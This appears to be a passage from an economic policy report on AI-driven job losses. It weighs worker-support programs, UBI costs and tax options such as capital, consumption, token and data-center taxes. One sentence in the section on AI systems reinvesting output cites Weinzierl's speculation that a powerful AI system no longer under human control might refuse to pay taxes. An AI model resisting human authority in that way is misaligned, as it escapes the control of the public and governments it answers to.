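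Four years may have been too short, and they included the Great Recession. People who joined TAA may also have had worse prospects than the unemployed workers in the comparison group. Hyman addressed that problem by using differences between government investigators. Some approved far more applications than others, even from the same industry, so whether a worker got help depended partly on who handled the application. Using twenty years of data, he estimated that people who trained under TAA gave up about $10,000 while training but earned $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded in states with short training courses. Hyman's method accounts better for differences between workers, so his results are stronger evidence of how TAA affected the people it reached.

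Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached far too few workers. Competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. In the program's first years, from 1962 to 1969, officials approved no applications. They approved 81 percent in 1980, but after the Reagan administration took a stricter approach, they approved fewer than 15 percent in each of the next two years. Even successful applicants often waited months or years for help.

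Much of the delay came from having to prove that trade had caused the layoff. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be even harder. If a company installs AI, loses a customer and moves some work abroad in the same year, nobody can say for certain which change led it to lay off an accountant. Equitable Growth therefore wants most support to cover all displaced workers, with extra help for those who face unusual harm. It also thinks it would be unfair to give more to a well-paid person displaced by AI than to a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. Dynan and colleagues raise the possibility of a middle course that covers mass layoffs, shrinking occupations or large pay cuts, which officials can check more easily than the role of AI.

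Wider coverage costs more, but new proposals suggest that it can be affordable. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by Brookings in autumn 2026, estimates the cost of a new strategy to protect workers from AI disruption. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that Anthropic proposes wage insurance even while unemployment is around 5 percent, along with training grants and tax incentives for companies that keep their staff. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not excuse failing to help workers today.

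### Training for jobs that exist

Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* starts with training and calls skills the most powerful defense against technological disruption. The United States has never spent much on training. Relative to GDP, its public spending on training and employment services is less than a fifth of the average among advanced economies.

That may be because the results have varied so much. Katz and colleagues describe a mixed record for US government programs, with few large and lasting gains in earnings. But they found substantial, persistent gains from programs that train people for industries where local employers are hiring. Those programs screen applicants, teach technical and workplace skills, and help with problems that might make someone drop out.

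Screening helps explain why these programs work, but it also limits whom they can help. A course that accepts the applicants most likely to succeed will have good results, but it may turn away a 58-year-old clerk with little other experience. The evidence is weakest for the 6.1 million workers with the least capacity to adapt.

AI could also make a new skill obsolete soon after someone learns it. Hyman suspects that the benefits of TAA training faded because technology kept changing what employers wanted. Dynan and colleagues therefore favor short courses, which let workers start a new job quickly and retrain later. But the gains from TAA lasted longer where the training was longer. A short course is probably better for learning to use new software, while a job such as nursing still requires years of study.

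Private money can pay for experiments but not for a national program. Former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo has raised $500 million for a fund called Raise Us, whose partners include Bank of America and Anthropic, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. Divided among 3 million displaced workers, that would be less than $170 each.

### Public jobs, especially in care

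None of this helps much if there are too few jobs. In that case, the government could employ people directly, as it did in the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million people, or 6 percent of a labor force of about 50 million. The same proportion of workers lose their jobs in Dynan and colleagues' most drastic scenario.

Construction now requires more skill and equipment than it did in the past. Dynan and colleagues think caring for children and older people would be a better fit for public jobs, because it is plainly useful and some of it needs little training or equipment. Many older people will also want care that they can't afford, so public workers would not necessarily take customers from private businesses. The economists expect machines to provide more of this care, but doubt that they will replace all of the physical and emotional support that people give.

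In *A people-first vision for the future of work*, Brookings imagines a country that spends the gains from AI on smaller school classes, less hurried nurses and better care for the elderly. Some of this work requires a degree, so displaced professionals could do it only after years of training. The simpler care jobs usually pay much less than office work. Edwards suggests letting unemployed people choose public work instead of benefits, starting with an expansion of the national service program AmeriCorps. Making it a choice would avoid forcing people into care work they dislike, which would be bad for them and for the people in their care.

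Work also seems to matter for reasons other than pay. In an experiment, Hussam and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees paid work and others only cash. Employment improved well-being more than the cash did, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Refugees in a camp have few other things to do, so the effect might be weaker elsewhere. But in a survey of 12,000 Americans, 67 percent thought a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39 percent chose guaranteed public jobs and 31 percent chose a universal payment.

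In *On AI* (2026), Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues that full employment should be the central goal. He criticizes universal payments as a way of coping with permanent joblessness instead of reducing it. His argument is strongest if AI leaves plenty of useful work for people. If machines eventually do nearly everything better, a jobs program could become an expensive way to keep people busy.

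### Earlier retirement and shorter weeks

Governments could also try to share the remaining work among more people. If 6 percent of workers lost their jobs, spreading the remaining hours evenly over everyone would shorten a 40-hour week to 37.6 hours. Congress could also help older workers retire earlier by lowering the age for full Social Security benefits, which it has raised from 65 to 67, or the Medicare age, which is 65. One purpose of Social Security when it began in the 1930s was to open up jobs for younger people.

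Retirement may be easier to accept than unemployment. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job reported little change. The researchers think this is because society expects retired people not to work.

Workers who leave a job often have different skills from those who need one. An electrician who retires at 63 does not free up a job for a paralegal. Shorter weeks can also reduce workers' income, because 6 percent fewer hours means 6 percent less pay unless hourly wages rise.

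Lowering the retirement age would also cost money for decades. Someone who claims Social Security at 65 now receives about 87 percent of a full benefit. Paying the full amount would add about $3,200 a year for someone whose full benefit is $24,000. If 4 million more people began receiving that increase each year, the annual cost would pass $100 billion within a decade, even though many of them would have retired at 65 anyway. A pension only for older people who had lost their jobs would cost much less, but it would not open up jobs for anyone else.

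### Why universal basic income costs so much

A universal basic income (UBI) would avoid most eligibility problems. Nobody would have to prove that they lost their job because of AI, and young people without a work history would receive the same amount as everyone else. But most of the money would go to people who had not lost a job.

Dynan and colleagues use the example of a payment of $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person. Paying it to about 340 million people would cost $5.1 trillion, nearly as much as the government spends on everything except defense and interest. Limiting it to the country's 275 million adults would lower the cost to about $4.1 trillion.

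It would be a long time before extra revenue from AI could pay for this. If the government collected 15 percent of AI profits, as the economists assume, AI would have to generate $34 trillion in new profit to cover the cost, more than the entire US economy produces today.

These figures overstate the burden on taxpayers, because the government could tax the payment back from people who don't need it. Someone who received $15,000 and paid $15,000 more in tax would be no better or worse off. Even so, Congress would have to raise the full $5.1 trillion, about 17 percent of GDP, in taxes unless it borrowed or cut other programs.

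Replacing existing benefits would make UBI cheaper but could hurt the people who rely on them. The average Social Security retirement benefit is more than $22,500 a year, so the average retiree would lose over $7,500 a year if UBI replaced it. Hoynes and Rothstein concluded that, compared with existing programs, UBI would direct a much larger share of support to childless people who are neither elderly nor disabled, and more to middle-income households than to poor ones.

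The cost is a greater concern than the risk that people would stop working. In one of the largest American trials, Vivalt and colleagues followed 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group who received $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked an hour or two less per week than the comparison group. Jones and Marinescu found that Alaska's annual payment to residents did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. Kearney and Mogstad doubt that such results apply to a large, permanent program. Someone who knows the money will stop after three years has good reason to keep a job. But in an economy with too few jobs, it would do little harm if some people chose to work less.

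### How much of the budget gain would be left?

A simple example puts the costs on the same scale. Suppose 3 million people a year lose jobs that paid $60,000, and their next jobs pay $45,000. If all of them used each program, the annual costs would be roughly as follows:

| Measure | Cost per person | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six more months of unemployment benefits at half pay | $15,000 | $45 billion |
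| Wage insurance for half of the pay cut, for two years, with no limit | $15,000 | $45 billion |
| A training course | $10,000 | $30 billion |
| A year in a public care job, including overheads | $50,000 | $150 billion |
| UBI for the whole population | $15,000 | $5,100 billion |

The first three measures together would cost $120 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of GDP. Over thirty years, this would add about 12 percentage points to the debt ratio. Dynan and colleagues' milder job-loss scenario shows a 49-point improvement in that ratio, of which about 37 points would remain. The actual cost would probably be lower, because many people would find work before their benefits ran out or would not need training.

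Riedl estimates that displacement would cost 15 to 40 percent of $1 trillion in new revenue, or $150 billion to $400 billion in 2036, which is 0.3 to 0.9 percent of GDP. The example falls near the low end of that range, partly because Riedl also counts lost taxes, Medicaid and food assistance. She assumes that either 2 million to 3 million mid-career workers are jobless at any given time, or 4 million to 5 million young people start out in worse jobs or none. The programs in the table would help the mid-career workers much more, which is another reason to give more thought to people starting their careers.

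Riedl's percentages can also be applied to the Harvard and Brookings scenario, in which AI brings in new revenue worth about 1.8 percent of GDP a year. Spending 15 to 40 percent of that revenue on displaced workers would add roughly 8 to 22 points to the debt ratio and leave an improvement of 27 to 41 points.

Support is much harder to afford if the jobs never come back. Public jobs for the 10 million people displaced in the drastic scenario would cost $500 billion a year. Running such a program at full size for thirty years would cancel the whole 49-point improvement. If it grew gradually along with the job losses, it would cancel less than half, and the government would recover some of the money through taxes and lower spending on other benefits.

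Riedl estimates that even a universal benefit of $3,000 a year would push the total cost above the new revenue. The benefit would come to only $250 a month, too little for a person without a job to live on.

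## Which taxes could replace revenue from wages?

If wages supplied less of the federal government's revenue, Congress could raise more from profits, wealth or consumer spending, or it could tax AI directly. A ten-point fall in labor's share of national income could cost the government about $330 billion a year. The table shows what each tax would need to raise that amount if nobody changed their behavior:

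| What the government taxes | Who pays first | What would raise $330 billion a year | Likely change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate profits | Companies | A rate of about 39% instead of 21% | Companies move profits abroad |
| Untaxed gains at death | Estates or heirs | 23.8% of $1.4 trillion in gains | Owners sell sooner or give more away |
| Wealth | Rich households | 3.3% a year on $10 trillion of assets | Owners move away or understate values |
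| Consumer spending | Shoppers | About 1.7% on all of it | More unreported sales |
| Sales of AI services | AI companies | 3% on $11 trillion of sales | Customers use less AI |
| Data centers' electricity | Operators | About $1.90 per kilowatt-hour | Operators save power or build abroad |

The electricity figure comes from a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas, which would raise $1.76 billion a year at one cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A tax on consumer spending needs only a low rate because Americans spend about $20 trillion a year. AI sales would have to exceed a third of today's US economy for a 3 percent tax on them to raise as much.

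### Higher taxes on profits and capital gains

The simplest way to tax capital more is to raise existing rates. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Liscow to return the top income tax rate and the corporate rate to earlier levels. Liscow would also end stepped-up basis, which lets heirs avoid income tax on gains that built up before the owner's death. Liscow argues that existing taxes already reach most of what rich people earn, even counting gains on assets they haven't sold. For the top 0.1 percent, these taxes reach about 60 percent of income after adjusting for inflation. Congress could therefore raise more revenue without risking a constitutional challenge or having to value every private company.

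The economists' method for their drastic scenario, in which owners of capital take all the gains, gives a rough idea of the effects:

| Policy | Tax rate on capital income from AI | Reduction in 2056 debt, points of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | 15% | 49 |
| End stepped-up basis | 16% | 54 |
| Corporate rate of 35% | 20% | 70 |
| Tax gains every year at 25.9% | 20% | 70 |
| Corporate rate of 35% and annual tax on gains | 24% | 87 |

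These estimates ignore changes in behavior. They use the economists' 10 percent rate on ordinary investment returns and their proportional reduction for tax evasion. Ending stepped-up basis has the smallest effect because owners could still put off the tax for decades. In this calculation, it raises the effective tax on gains from a third of the full rate to half.

Senator Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax gains on publicly traded shares every year. Owners of assets that are harder to value could wait to pay until they sold, but would then pay extra to cancel the benefit of delaying the tax. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, present this as one way to tax AI wealth as it builds up. They admit that such reforms face technical and legal problems, and suggest a stronger corporate tax as a backup.

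One of those problems is falling share prices. If an investor's AI shares rise by $1 million one year and fall by the same amount the next, the investor has paid tax on a gain that no longer exists. A fair system would have to refund the tax or let the investor deduct the loss, so the government's revenue would rise and fall with the stock market.

### Would companies invest less or move abroad?

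Higher taxes on capital can reduce saving and investment, which would slow growth and offset some of the extra revenue. The size of this effect depends on which profits the government taxes. Economists distinguish the normal return, which is just enough to make an investment worthwhile, from economic rent, which is any profit above that, such as a monopoly's extra profit.

Immediate write-offs already exempt most of the normal return on equipment from tax, so a higher corporate rate does little to discourage ordinary investment in equipment. It also collects more from companies with very high profits. Even Muresianu, who opposes special taxes on AI, suggests using full deductions to focus the corporate tax on these profits.

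The argument works less well for risky new companies. Suppose investors put $100 into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and one returns $1,200, for a total gain of 20 percent. If the government taxed the winner's $1,100 profit at 21 percent but gave no relief for the other nine losses, it would collect $231, and the investors would be left with $969 of their original $1,000. The $1,100 profit looks like economic rent, but much of it was compensation for the risk of failure. Large companies are less affected because they can deduct one project's losses from another's profits.

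Companies can also move unusually profitable projects to other countries. If a project earns $30 million above its normal return, the company would keep $19.5 million of that at a 35 percent tax rate and $25.5 million at 15 percent. If the project could operate equally well in either place, the company would choose the country with the lower rate. Dynan and colleagues warn that a tax increase will therefore raise less revenue and do more harm to growth unless countries coordinate.

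To limit this, Wamhoff and colleagues point to bills that would impose a robust tax on American companies' foreign profits when other governments tax them too little. Taxes on shareholders are also harder to avoid by building abroad, because the United States taxes American shareholders on their worldwide income, but foreign shareholders would escape most of these taxes.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, gives a political reason to accept some lost investment. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, even though standard theory advises against taxing the normal return. Weinzierl thinks they do so partly because these taxes make people see the economic system as legitimate. Slower growth in capital would also matter less in a society that AI had made very rich. That argument is less persuasive if AI boosts productivity by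 only half a point, because the country would still need the investment.

### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, the country's biggest test yet of a state wealth tax. It would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to replace lost federal money for health care. Fifty-two percent of voters opposed it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from introducing taxes on people's financial assets. Only another public vote can lift the ban. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) describes it as a new obstacle to wealth taxes.

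Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and California would lose their income tax. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had already started cutting ties with the state, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). But California's billionaires paid only about 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025, according to research by Boll, Saez and Zucman that Dynan and colleagues cite. At that rate, someone with $10 billion would pay about $20 million a year, compared with a single payment of $500 million under Proposition 40. If that person paid the wealth tax and then left, the lost income tax would take 25 years to cancel the gain, ignoring interest. If they left before the wealth tax applied, the state would collect neither tax.

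Founders could also lose control of their companies if they sell shares to pay the tax. Mark Zuckerberg made a deal with Meta to help him pay without losing his stake, and said he would stay in California for eight years.

Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat Proposition 40, California's proposed wealth tax (Hwang, 2026), and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The defeat doesn't show that voters oppose taxing the rich. In the same election, Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000. Washington's voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's approved higher rates for high earners. Taxes on large incomes seem easier to pass than taxes on assets. The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028. Proposition 42 does not bind Congress, but it is unclear whether the Constitution allows a federal wealth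 tax.

### From taxing wages to taxing spending

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines take over more of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments shift from taxing wages toward taxing consumption during this stage.

A formula from their model shows why higher taxes on wages would eventually stop working:

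maximum wage tax revenue, as a share of output = s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is the labor share, and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes reduce their pay. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 percent of income, a wage tax could raise at most 46 percent of output. If labor's share falls to 20 percent, the maximum is 18 percent. Federal, state and local taxes now total about 25 percent of GDP. If labor's share fell below about 29 percent, no wage tax could raise that much. Wage tax revenue could still grow in dollars if AI made the economy much larger.

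A consumption tax would fall on owners of capital as well as workers. If it adds 25 percent to prices, $100 buys $80 of goods, whether the money came from wages, dividends or old savings. It also leaves the reward for saving unchanged. Suppose someone has $100 and can double it by investing. With the consumption tax, they can buy $80 of goods now or $160 later, still twice as much. If the government instead taxed the investment gain at 20 percent, they would have $100 now or $180 later, and less reason to invest.

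Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to replace every existing tax. Replacing only the $1.8 trillion in federal payroll taxes would take a tax of about 9 percent on all consumer spending. If Congress exempted half of that spending, such as rent and medical care, the rate would be about 18 percent, close to the VAT rate in many European countries.

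The usual objection to a consumption tax is that poor households spend a larger share of their income than rich ones, so they would pay a larger share of it in tax. Congress could send part of the revenue back in equal payments. Suppose it combined a 10 percent consumption tax with $3,000 a year for each person. Someone who spent $20,000 before tax would pay $2,000 and gain $1,000 overall, while someone who spent $200,000 would pay $17,000 more than they received. The payments would use about half of the revenue. Korinek and Lockwood also suggest taxing each person's income minus their net savings, at rates that rise with spending.

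A bigger problem could be that a consumption tax raises money too slowly. Suppose $100 of wages becomes profit, and the owner spends $20 and reinvests $80. A 10 percent consumption tax collects $2 now and the rest only when the owner spends the remaining money, although laid-off workers need help immediately. The delay has one advantage. Dynan and colleagues point out that lawmakers could introduce the tax after AI had made some people extremely rich and still tax most of that wealth, because the owners would not have spent it yet. But the tax would also fall on retirees who had already paid income tax on the money they saved.

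Very high rates would encourage people to evade the tax or do more for themselves. A tax on dishwashers, for example, makes washing by hand more attractive because the time it takes isn't taxed. Economists estimate that the economic loss from such changes in behavior grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a 20 percent tax causes about four times the loss of a 10 percent tax. Korinek and Lockwood therefore think governments might eventually tax easily monitored digital services more heavily than goods that people can sell on the black market.

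### Why tax chatbots for consumers but spare AI in factories?

AI companies measure usage in tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that their models process. In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would allow a token tax on people who use AI for themselves, but would exempt companies that use it to produce something else. They would treat robot services the same way, so a family might pay tax on a robot cleaning service, while a factory would pay no special tax on its robots.

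Suppose a hospital can process some records with a clerk for $100 or with AI for $95. A 10 percent tax on all AI use would raise the AI price to $104.50, so the hospital would choose the clerk. The work would cost $5 more than necessary, and the government would collect no AI tax. If the government taxed the final service instead, the hospital would owe the same tax with either method, so it would choose the cheaper one.

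A VAT already works this way, because businesses can reclaim the tax they pay on their supplies. Applying it to AI would still require some difficult distinctions, such as between work and personal use when a freelancer uses one chatbot subscription for both.

Muresianu lists Korinek and Lockwood among the supporters of taxes on tokens, robots and digital services. In their paper, however, they favor broad consumption taxes and warn against taxing productive equipment for now, so their position is closer to Muresianu's than this description suggests.

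Exempting businesses would also limit the revenue. If consumers spent $100 billion a year on AI, a 10 percent tax would raise $10 billion, or about 0.2 percent of federal receipts. AI services are worth including in a general consumption tax, but a tax on them alone would replace little of the revenue from taxes on wages.

### When AI systems reinvest nearly everything

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it to build more computers, power plants and robots. People consume little of this output, so a consumption tax would miss most of it.

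A milder version of the problem already exists, because companies that keep reinvesting their profits owe little corporate tax and their shareholders can delay capital gains tax by not selling.

Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such a system to harvesting a forest, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their basic model, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the value people place on consumption next year compared with consumption this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. The tax applies to the AI system's capital as well as its new output, so it takes far more than a 4 percent tax on profit would.

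For example, AI capital worth $100 trillion might grow to $120 trillion in a year. A 4 percent tax would raise $4.8 trillion and leave $115.2 trillion to keep growing. If people cared more about sharing the gains evenly between present and future, the model's recommended rate would be about 11 percent, which would raise almost $13 trillion in the first year. But the capital would grow more slowly, and after about 14 years the 4 percent tax would raise more each year.

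Weinzierl doubts that taxation would mean much if humans were no longer in control, because an AI system that powerful might refuse to pay. If humans were still in control, governments could adapt their existing corporate taxes. They would need to limit write-offs and interest deductions, which now keep much of the income they would want to tax untaxed.

### What lawmakers and OpenAI have proposed

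In December 2026 all of the following remained proposals:

| Proposal | Main tax | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ron Wyden's data-center plan | A low single-digit tax on gross receipts, and fewer tax breaks | Staff paper of August 6, with a draft bill promised for the fall |
| Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054 | No immediate write-off for AI data centers | Introduced July 21 |
| Representative Greg Casar's H.R. 10044 | A tax on AI use that rises with unemployment | Introduced August 6 and sent to committee |
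| Representative Andrea Salinas's H.R. 10102 | One cent per kilowatt-hour for data centers | Introduced in August |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's S. 4825 | A one-time tax that large AI companies would pay in shares | Introduced in summer 2026 |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Undecided, possibly on AI companies' profits or revenue | Proposal without a specific tax |
| OpenAI's policy paper | Taxes on automated labor, capital gains and corporate income | Company paper without rates |

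Republicans control both chambers of Congress, so these bills have little chance of passing soon. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Wyden's plan, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), is the most detailed of the data-center proposals. It estimates that the largest companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centers this year. The plan would stop companies from immediately deducting the full cost of equipment for new data centers. Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would do the same.

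Most of the revenue from ending those write-offs would come early. If companies spent $700 billion every year on US equipment and deducted it evenly over five years, their first-year deduction would fall from $700 billion to $140 billion. At a 21 percent tax rate, they would owe up to $118 billion more that year. By the fifth year, deductions for old and new purchases would again total $700 billion, so the extra revenue would stop unless investment kept growing. The actual amounts would be lower, because some of the money goes to buildings or foreign sites, and some companies have too little profit to use their deductions.

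The tax on gross receipts would provide steadier revenue but ignore profit. At a rate of 3 percent, a data center with $100 million in receipts would owe $3 million whether it made $40 million or lost money. Many technology companies also use their own data centers without charging anyone, so for companies with more than, say, $25 billion in data-center assets, the staff would estimate minimum receipts from operating costs, part of the cost of equipment and a profit markup. To spare older facilities, most companies would be exempt on equipment installed before 2024.

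Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a proposal in the U.S. Congress, would tax AI use and spend the money on jobs in areas such as construction and child care. According to PolicyRisk, the tax would start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for transactions. The rates would rise if a measure of unemployment that includes people who have given up looking for work exceeded 5 percent. At 3 percent, each $100 billion in AI sales would bring in $3 billion, enough to employ 60,000 people at $50,000 each.

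Tokens are awkward to tax because companies define them differently and can change the definition. Rep. Greg Casar said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that the bill would therefore tax either tokens or AI revenue, whichever was higher. A company that uses a freely available model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself, according to his office.

Casar wants to tax AI instead of profits because, he argues, AI use would grow as unemployment grew. The two might rise together during a wave of automation. But an oil shock or banking crisis could also raise unemployment, and the bill would then increase the tax on AI even if AI had caused none of the job losses.

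Sanders has also supported ending full write-offs for equipment and adding taxes on automation, according to Muresianu. Kelly has left the choice of tax open, so nobody can estimate what his fund would raise or who would pay.

In a spring 2026 paper, OpenAI warned that AI could erode the payroll taxes that support Social Security and other programs, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. It proposed new taxes and rewards for companies that keep and retrain workers. OpenAI's support for taxes it might have to pay is notable, but it commits the company to very little because the paper gives no rates or method of collection. Critics called the paper a "policymercial" because parts of it read like advertising for AI products.

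### Does the tax code favor machines over workers?

Supporters of taxing automation argue that the government already encourages companies to automate. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), whose research Dynan and colleagues cite, found that the tax code favors investing in capital over employing people. Wamhoff and colleagues compare a $500,000 machine with an employee who earns $500,000 over ten years. The company can deduct the machine's full price at once, even if it borrows the money and repays the loan over ten years, but it deducts the employee's pay year by year.

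Muresianu disputes this, because companies can also deduct everything they pay their workers. Before the 2025 tax law made immediate write-offs permanent, companies often had to wait years to deduct the full cost of equipment. Muresianu is mostly right on this narrow point, because a company that pays cash for a machine deducts the cost when it pays, just as it does with wages.

Immediate write-offs already remove most of the tax on an ordinary investment, so also deducting the interest on money borrowed to make it can turn the tax into a subsidy. Wamhoff and colleagues note that even many supporters of immediate write-offs see this combination as a potential tax shelter. Congress could limit interest deductions without having to define AI.

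Payroll taxes can also favor machines. Suppose an employer spends $100 on a worker, including its own share of payroll tax. The government takes about $14 in payroll tax, and the worker gets $86 before income tax. A machine that does the same job for $95 is cheaper for the employer, even though the worker would do it for $86. The bias is smaller if wages fall to offset the tax, because the worker then costs the employer less. It is probably largest where a minimum wage or a union contract keeps pay from falling.

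Eliminating payroll taxes would reduce the cost of employing people by roughly 15 percent, according to Dynan and colleagues. But it would remove a third of federal revenue and weaken the link between work and benefits. Cutting payroll taxes for the lowest-paid workers would cost less and help where the bias is likely to be strongest.

Korinek and Lockwood also describe a case for taxing some automation to change what companies invent. Research by Korinek and Stiglitz suggests a tax on robots could push companies toward tools that make workers more productive. Such a tax could be worthwhile when compensating displaced workers through taxes and benefits is costly. It would stop working once AI could do nearly every job better than people, because there would be little human work left to improve.

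### Would taxing capital do more than taxing AI?

Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center argue that lawmakers would achieve more by improving how they tax capital income than by singling out AI. It is hard for an AI tax to both slow the technology and raise a lot of money. A tax that discourages people from using AI leaves less to tax, while one that doesn't will raise money but do little to protect jobs.

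They also expect the base of a compute tax, the computing power used to build or run AI, to shrink as companies learn to train models more efficiently. A fixed tax on tokens would instead become heavier relative to the price as prices fall. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10 percent to a price of $10 per million, but doubles a price of $1.

The estimates support Gordon and Patel's view. In the scenario where capital takes all the gains, raising the corporate rate to 35 percent would reduce debt by about another 21 percentage points of GDP. Salinas's electricity tax would raise about $53 billion over thirty years, or less than 0.2 percent of one year's GDP. Higher taxes on capital would also apply to businesses, such as banks and retailers, that profit from AI without selling it.

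ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* makes a broader case against compute taxes. It warns that they would slow productivity growth, hurt smaller companies most and push data centers to countries such as Brazil and Mexico. Taxes on American hardware do risk driving data centers abroad. Wyden's staff have not yet decided how to treat foreign data centers that serve US customers. A tax on AI use in the United States would avoid most of that risk, because customers would owe it wherever the computers were.

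ITIF is less convincing when it plays down the danger to workers. It estimates that at most 8 percent of jobs, or about 13 million, are at high risk of automation. That is more than the number lost in the Harvard and Brookings economists' most drastic scenario. Many of the workers affected would find other jobs, as ITIF says, but the number is large enough to justify planning for lost revenue.

Bunn and Muresianu (2026) point out in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* that existing taxes already collect money from AI. Loudoun County, Virginia, for example, lowered residents' taxes in 2025 partly because its data centers paid so much property tax. Rising AI share prices should also produce capital gains tax when investors sell. This is a good argument against an emergency tax now, although deferral and stepped-up basis would delay or erase some of the capital gains revenue.

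A special tax makes more sense when it pays for a particular harm. If data centers strain the power grid and raise other customers' bills, a charge on their electricity could make them cover the cost and encourage them to use less. But the charge should reflect the damage they do, and there is no reason to expect that to equal the revenue lost from wages.

Ending special tax breaks for data centers has wider support. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes blocking data centers but expects companies to build them without subsidies, Leddy reports. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). That is more than Salinas's tax would raise each year nationwide.

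## Should governments act before the effects are clear?

Dynan and colleagues think Congress should consider starting now, on a small scale, with a few of the programs and taxes that economists have proposed, rather than waiting until AI has visibly changed jobs and incomes. They describe this as a kind of insurance. The government would accept a modest cost to be better prepared for outcomes that may never happen.

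### The case for waiting

The right policy depends on how AI affects the economy. If a few companies charge monopoly prices for AI, public ownership of their shares could bring in a lot of money. If competition drives the price close to cost, those shares would be worth much less, and customers would already be getting the gains. Wage insurance helps people who find new jobs at lower pay, but does nothing for people who never find one. A government that waits can fit its policy to the problem and avoid paying for programs that turn out to be unnecessary.

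Dynan and colleagues accept this advantage but warn that waiting involves two delays. Economists need time to collect data and understand a change, and lawmakers then need time to agree on a response. The best-known study of the jobs lost to Chinese competition, by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, came out in 2013, long after most of those jobs had gone. Endorsing Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a bill to support workers, former White House chief digital officer Jason Goldman recalls that internet policy also arrived years after the consequences.

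The first delay is probably shorter now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their payroll study of young workers less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. But economists still disagree about what the study proves, and better data won't make Congress act faster.

Congress can act quickly in an emergency, as it did in March 2020 when it expanded unemployment benefits within weeks of the first pandemic shutdowns. But many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each worker's former pay, so lawmakers added a flat $600 a week, and many low-paid workers received more than they had earned. That experience is a good reason to modernize those systems in advance, even if Congress waits to decide how generous benefits should be.

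The economists also worry that if owners of capital take most of the gains from AI, they may be strong enough to block higher taxes or public ownership by the time the data are conclusive. Billionaires have already spent $378 million to defeat California's wealth tax. But visible hardship can win support for large reforms. Congress created Social Security and the public jobs programs of the 1930s while unemployment was above 14 percent. Waiting therefore looks riskiest if AI greatly raises profits without causing mass unemployment, because the owners would gain influence while the public would have less reason to demand change.

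### Two small programs

Dynan and colleagues' examples of early action are a modernized form of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) on a limited scale and modest purchases of shares through a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned fund that holds assets for the public. If the worst scenarios came true, Congress could expand both programs faster than it could create new ones.

Dynan told Harvard Griffin GSAS that people can agree to prepare without agreeing on what AI will do or how big the government should be. This seems truer of help for laid-off workers than of public ownership, since people would argue about the size of government if it proposed to own companies.

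A small program may not grow when people need it. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had existed for almost forty years when Chinese imports surged, yet it reached only a small share of the people who lost their jobs. To work as insurance, a new version would need funding that rises automatically with the number of eligible workers and rules simple enough for officials to apply quickly.

### How owning shares differs from taxing profits

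The government already has something like an ownership stake in companies, because it taxes their profits at 21 percent. Dynan and colleagues see three possible advantages in owning shares as well.

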